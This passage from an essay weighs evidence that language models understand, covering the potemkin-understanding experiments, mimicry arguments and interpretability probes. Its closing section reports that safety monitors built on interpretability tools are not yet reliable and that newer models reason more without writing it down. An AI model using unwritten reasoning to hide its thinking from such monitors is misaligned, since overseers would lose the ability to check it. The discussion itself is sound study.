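| --- | --- |
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They held that the best models had already reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third.

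Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" to mean breadth across many domains and real depth within them, which describes what a system can do. Understanding differs from this because it concerns whether a system grasps a particular subject or sentence. A person could understand beekeeping thoroughly and be bad at everything else. If the *Nature* comment is right about intelligence, this supports the claim that models understand only if understanding best explains how they do so many things well, which someone could deny while accepting every test result.

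### Problems whose answers nobody has written down

The third tier also provides the fairer test that the octopus story needs, because the training text can't contain the solution to an open problem. A system that only stitches together pieces of that text has almost no chance of proving something that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, so such a proof is strong evidence that a model does more than that. If software has checked the proof, readers can't have imagined its correctness. The proof is weaker evidence against the view that the model searches extremely well without grasping what it finds. Mathematics is also where conceptual role comes closest to being all there is to meaning, so an octopus that had listened to two mathematicians might become good at mathematics and still be unable to help someone fend off a bear.

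### Objections to the *Nature* comment

The physicist Jochen Szangolies objects that Chen and colleagues define intelligence by behaviour but argue as if behaviour were evidence for it. They do informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. If that is what intelligence is, doing the tasks isn't evidence of something further. Their argument is consistent, though, if they mean that intelligence is the general ability and that passing a limited set of tests is evidence that a system has it.

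That reading is open to the lookup-table objection. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the definition fails because a big enough table could do any task that involves typing. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour but says the inference must use everything we know, including how the thing was made. A glance is enough to identify a fruit in a grocery shop, but it wouldn't be if we learned that many people had been making convincing fake fruit.

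Maudlin is right about this, and the table of quacking birds illustrates the same point, since the test got worse as more non-ducks quacked. But he also said no when another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him that such a machine was intelligent. He added that language models *prove* that an unintelligent system with generally good output needn't be bigger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument is about.

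Alfredo Vannacci (2026) raised a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. We have no alternative explanation of human cognitive behaviour, but engineers built language models, and their mechanism is known to be the statistical optimisation of next-word prediction. He thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without appealing to understanding. In his view, establishing artificial general intelligence would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

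No machine could meet that standard, because a complete description of any computer's workings accounts for everything it does. Humans would also fail it if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, but we would hardly conclude that nobody had ever understood anything. "Next-word prediction" also explains less than Vannacci suggests. The phrase describes how developers trained the model and the form in which it produces answers, but not how it arrives at a correct proof instead of an incorrect one. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* comment with three others, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged".

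Szangolies also objects that Chen and colleagues excuse the models' failures as the mark of an "alien" intelligence. If successes count as evidence of intelligence, failures have to count against it. Suppose a system that understands a subject gets 95% of the questions right and one that doesn't gets 50%. A right answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 (0.95 divided by 0.5) and a wrong answer has a ratio of 0.1 (0.05 divided by 0.5), so it takes four right answers to outweigh a wrong one. Calling the intelligence alien excuses a mistake only if there is an independent reason to expect an intelligent system of that type to make it. Chen and colleagues can reasonably say that we don't think less of humans for being unable to move eight arms independently, as an octopus can, but they can't say the same about a mistake in reasoning.

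### Does invertibility rule out novelty?

Szangolies also argues that language models can't produce anything new because they are invertible functions. A function is invertible if you can work out the input from the output. Szangolies seems to assume that if the input is recoverable, the output is only the input rearranged.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost certainly (with probability one) lead to different internal states in standard models, given the usual random starting weights and ordinary training. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the internal states, word by word, by trying possible next words until one produces the observed state.

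The theorem is about a model's internal states, though, not the text it writes. Many different questions get the answer "yes", so nobody can recover the question from that answer alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that language models are invertible only in a restricted sense, not in the strict mathematical sense, which also requires every possible output to come from some input.

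Szangolies's conclusion wouldn't follow even if the written output were invertible. If a mathematician always copied out the question before answering it, her answers would be an invertible function of the questions, because you could recover every question from them, but her proofs could still be new. Invertibility means that nothing from the input is lost, and it doesn't limit what can be added. A model can add a great deal, because its answer depends on billions of trained weights as well as on the prompt. If being implicit in the axioms kept a proof from being new, no human would ever have proved anything new either.

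### Making things up

Szangolies argues that language models aren't intelligent because they make things up. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues answer this objection by saying that people are prone to false memories and cognitive biases too, and we don't conclude that they lack intelligence. A commenter on Daily Nous argues that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers might be wrong, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. This difference may be one of degree, since Piantadosi and Hill cite 2022 research in which models could estimate with some accuracy how likely they were to answer a question correctly.

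A student who guesses on every question she can't answer may understand the rest of the course as well as one who leaves those questions blank, but she lacks, or doesn't show, a sense of where her knowledge ends. A language model's fabrications are therefore evidence that it lacks this part of understanding, but they don't disprove the rest.

### Treating a model as if it understands

Van Dijk and colleagues (2023) call for nuance in the debate and take a more practical view. They argue that we can't observe understanding in other people either, and that we attribute it to them because this lets us predict what they will do without knowing how their brains work. If attributing understanding to a language model helps us in the same way, they argue, we have good reason to do it.

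Assuming that a model understands something works better for some predictions than for others. Someone who assumes that a model understands a proof will usually be right about whether it can answer follow-up questions or spot a missing step. But they shouldn't also expect it to tell them when it doesn't know something, as a conscientious colleague would, because a model can be good at working through a proof and still be bad at that.

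## How far imitation of human text weakens the evidence

The pond example can be changed to match Maudlin's fake fruit. If someone replaced the 900 birds that aren't ducks with decoys built to quack as often as the 100 ducks, hearing a quack would leave the chance that it came from a duck at 10%.

Far fewer decoys than this would spoil the test. If only 90 of the 900 are decoys, 81 of them quack, along with about 8 of the 810 ordinary birds. Since 90 ducks also quack, a quacking bird is a duck only about half the time, instead of 91% of the time.

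The argument from training history, which philosophers call the etiological strategy, is mainly that language models trained to continue human text would produce sentences that sound like understanding whether or not they understood anything. If so, those sentences are poor evidence of understanding, but they aren't evidence against it. The chance of a duck on the pond full of decoys is 10%, not zero, because learning about the decoys only cancels the evidence from the quack.

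### Gaming and mimicry

Philosophers have developed this argument further for feeling and consciousness than for understanding. A system trained on human writing can reproduce the signs we look for of sentience, the capacity to have feelings, whether or not it feels anything. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the *gaming problem*.

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2024) borrow the idea of a mimic from evolutionary biology. *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024) describes a mimic as having a superficial feature that a designer or natural selection shaped to resemble a superficial feature of something else. In slides for a talk, Pober and Schwitzgebel (2024) give the example of the viceroy butterfly, whose wings look like a monarch's. Monarchs are poisonous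 to birds, so a monarch's wing pattern indicates poison. The viceroy has its pattern because the resemblance keeps birds away. The slides list language models as mimics of consciousness, along with a toy that says "Hello".

Schwitzgebel and Pober think that if an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets you, you should assume it is conscious, because otherwise humans would be inexplicably lucky to be among the few sophisticated species that are. If a robot designed to mimic people greets you in the same way, they think you should doubt that it is conscious, because its design offers another explanation for the greeting. They recommend only doubt, and they concede that some convincing mimicry might require real consciousness.

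*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that if we denied a perfect mimic a mind, we would be using criteria we can't check in other people either. Turing made much the same objection to Jefferson. It is a good reply to someone who demands to see the robot's experiences, but a weaker one to Schwitzgebel and Pober, who doubt that the robot is conscious because of how engineers made it. We can find out how a robot was made, and we know that nobody designed other people to pass as conscious.

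The mimicry argument is somewhat weaker when applied to understanding. Many people have written that their tooth hurts, so a model can copy the sentence without having a toothache. If a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it can't have copied the solution.

### When training explains understanding away

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that an appeal to training makes a mental explanation superfluous only under two conditions:

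1. The two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.
2. The training explanation is the better one.

They think the first condition often isn't met. Explaining how a person's brain works doesn't show that the person never thought, and predicting text doesn't rule out reasoning either, because some predictions require it. For example, continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a problem in logic, and continuing "2 + 2 =" is one in arithmetic.

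A model could have memorised both of those answers, but not the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ such pairs. Even if the training text had 10¹⁴ words and every word were a different sum, it would cover fewer than one pair in 800,000. A model that reliably adds such numbers must have learned some method of adding, and it learned that method by getting better at prediction.

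In other cases the explanations do compete. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of a model that reports having experiences. Its training text contains many people's descriptions of their own experiences, which are plausibly enough to explain the report.

The second condition concerns which explanation is better. The training explanation is simpler, since it adds no mental states. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is also nearly empty, because "it was trained to predict text" fits whatever a model writes. If we say instead that a model can track other people's beliefs, we predict that it will pass other tests of that ability. They consider the objection that the training explanation also predicts something, that small changes to a test will make the model fail. They answer that this prediction comes from a further hypothesis, that the model matches surface patterns, and that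 the facts about training fit this hypothesis and its opposite equally well.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It decoded 51% correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an improbable one. The decoding rule is the same in both cases, so a system that just applied the rule would do equally well on both. We would expect this kind of difference from a system trained to produce probable text. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects their accuracy.

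### Tests that imitators fail

Facts about training are most useful for working out which behaviours a system could easily produce without understanding. If a system that understands a subject writes a decent summary of it 95% of the time, and an imitator does so just as often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a decent summary is no evidence either way. But if the system that understands solves a problem unlike any in the training text 60% of the time, and the imitator does so 1% of the time, a solution has a likelihood ratio of 60. It would raise a 10% chance that the system understands to 87%.

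Passing the harder test is much better evidence of understanding, although even a system that understands often fails it. The imitator's 1% is hard to measure. We can catch a few decoys on the pond and count their quacks, but people disagree about which language models, if any, are imitators. Programs that only count words are uncontroversially imitators, and they would fail such problems, but a program with a cleverer shortcut might do better. Experimenters therefore have to think of the shortcuts that could work and design problems that defeat them.

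How much a good answer proves also depends on what we want to infer from it. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish undemanding mental states, such as beliefs and desires, from demanding ones, such as consciousness. On one account, a belief is just an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Consciousness means having experiences, and many theorists think this requires a richly integrated mind. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore think we can legitimately attribute beliefs to a model that meets the undemanding conditions, even if human beliefs involve more. They urge caution about attributing consciousness.

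How far the mimicry argument applies to understanding depends on what understanding requires. If understanding falling objects means representing how distance depends on time and using that to answer questions, it is close to belief, and the EQUATION program has a little of it. Some people who deny that the imaginary chatbot Z understands say that understanding also requires experience. If they are right, good answers are much weaker evidence of understanding, and the mimicry argument applies in full.

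### Why exams work on people

A model's uneven performance is another reason for doubt. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor would start to suspect that the student had memorised the answers. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models often resemble this student, and that exams designed for people won't reveal the resemblance.

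An exam covers only a tiny share of the possible questions on a subject. It works on people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few, regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time.

Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise with the idea of a *keystone set*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*, and *F*ₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions such that the only *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of them is *f*\* itself. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation.

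For example, suppose people only ever have three ideas of what a haiku is: three lines of 5-7-5 syllables, three lines of 5-8-5, or any three short lines. Then asking whether a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku is enough to test whether a person has the right idea. Anyone with either of the wrong ideas will say yes, so a person who says no has the right one. But a machine might have a fourth idea, that a haiku is any three lines with 17 syllables in total. It would also reject the poem, which has 18, and so pass the test, even though it would wrongly accept a poem with lines of seven, five and five syllables.

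Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages, for a system that answers every question in a keystone set correctly but has the wrong concept. A machine that doesn't understand might often pass a good exam that a person without understanding would rarely pass, so a pass may be weaker evidence of understanding for a machine (a lower likelihood ratio).

### The potemkin experiment

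To find out how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could also use it.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
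| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify | Decide whether two words are a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that includes the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first figure is double the actual error rate for classification. Each classification question has two possible answers, so guessing gets half of them wrong, and the researchers doubled the rate to make chance equal 1. They didn't double the rates for generating and editing, so halving those would be a mistake.

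A more serious weakness is that the experiment has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues only give examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Some tasks were hard. One asked for a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose an action with a specified probability, and a student who can define that kind of equilibrium might well fail to construct a game that has one. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 failed none on psychological biases.

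Another of their tests depends less on how people would perform. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time (the paper's score is double this rate), which suggests that it had no stable concept, not even a wrong one. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time. But when o3-mini graded answers to questions it had written, about a third of its grades were wrong.

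All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates don't measure how often current models fail. The large gap between two models from one company also suggests that self-contradiction isn't a fixed property of language models. In their October 2026 textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues still count potemkins as a sign of shallow understanding, but they rely on the 2025 result.

### Can an explanation replace an exam?

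Leyton-Brown and Shoham trust explanations much more in *Understanding Understanding* (2024). They define understanding a subject as answering questions about it well enough. For example, the average score might have to be at least 0.7, with fewer than one ridiculous answer in 1,000. This is a definitional reading of the duck test, yet they concluded that the models of 2024 didn't understand any substantial subject, because the models gave ridiculous answers too often.

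To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 answers are ridiculous, an examiner would have to ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose to shorten the exam by asking for explanations, because a pupil who explains how to carry digits when adding has in effect answered many sums at once.

An explanation can replace 100 questions only if whoever gives it can also apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that the models they tested often couldn't. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. An examiner should therefore ask a model at least some of the 100 questions, even when its explanation is correct.

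### Competence and performance

Failing a task doesn't always mean lacking the ability. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, its use on a particular occasion. A child who understands false beliefs may still fail a test of them because the wording of the question confuses her. Language models were long known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model receives the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter. The mistake therefore comes more from the form of the input than from poor reasoning.

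This is a good excuse because we have independent evidence for the chunks. It may also explain some potemkins, since haikus, sonnets, slant rhymes and anapests all depend on syllables or sounds, and a model trained on text has no audio to learn from. But it can't explain why a model that has correctly defined the sunk cost fallacy fails to recognise a case of it.

Grzankowski and colleagues also compare some of the models' errors with human ones. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although Noah built the Ark. Some models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father has died and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy, calling him "my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, but some models gave the same answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. The comparison shows that a system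 can make this kind of mistake and still be able to reason. But in both cases the answer came from a familiar pattern and wasn't checked against the question, so neither answer shows any understanding of that question.

### What looking inside adds

Even someone who defines understanding by behaviour alone has a reason to examine a model's internals. Examiners can ask only some of the questions, and knowing whether a program is a LOOK-UP or an EQUATION helps to predict how it will answer the rest. Leyton-Brown and Shoham, who define understanding this way, hold instead that probing an agent's internal state adds nothing useful to what its answers show.

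Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence that a model encodes information from evidence that it uses that information. To find out what a model encodes, researchers use a *probe*, a small program trained to predict some fact from the model's internal activity. A powerful enough probe may learn to work out the fact itself rather than read it from the model. Even if the model does encode the fact, it may not use it to produce its answers. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal activity and check whether the answers change to match.

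In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. Using a probe, they could read from the model's internal activity which squares were occupied and by which side. When they edited this internal board, the model's next moves changed to ones that were legal on the edited board. A system that had only memorised which moves tend to follow which would have no internal board to edit, so this is strong evidence that the model had learned something about the game that produced its training text.

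An Othello board is much simpler than the world that ordinary language describes. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that comes a little closer to that world. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a text grid. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the whole grid. It failed when they scrambled the directions, which destroyed the relations between them. This suggests that GPT-3 had learned from text how directions relate to each other and could apply those relations to a new setting. However, the researchers tested the model's answers and didn't trace how it produced them.

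There is still little evidence about how models produce their answers. According to van Duijn and colleagues, there are many behavioural tests of linguistic understanding, a growing number of studies of what information models encode, and few studies that show which of that information models use. Studies of this last kind require access to a model's weights, so most researchers can do them only on small models and narrow tasks.

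Newer tools try to read a model's intermediate steps directly. A model that works out the capital of the state containing Dallas should represent Texas before answering Austin, whereas one that has memorised the answer need not. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In their tests, it found the intermediate concepts used in the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

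Anthropic's interpretability team no longer puts most of its effort into explaining models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main line of defence. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had also given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals.

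Lindsey also says that looking inside models is becoming more important because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The reasoning a model writes out is therefore a less complete guide to how it reached its answer.

Cammarata still thinks a full explanation is possible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, such as a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers should become able to repeat the Othello experiment on the models people argue about.
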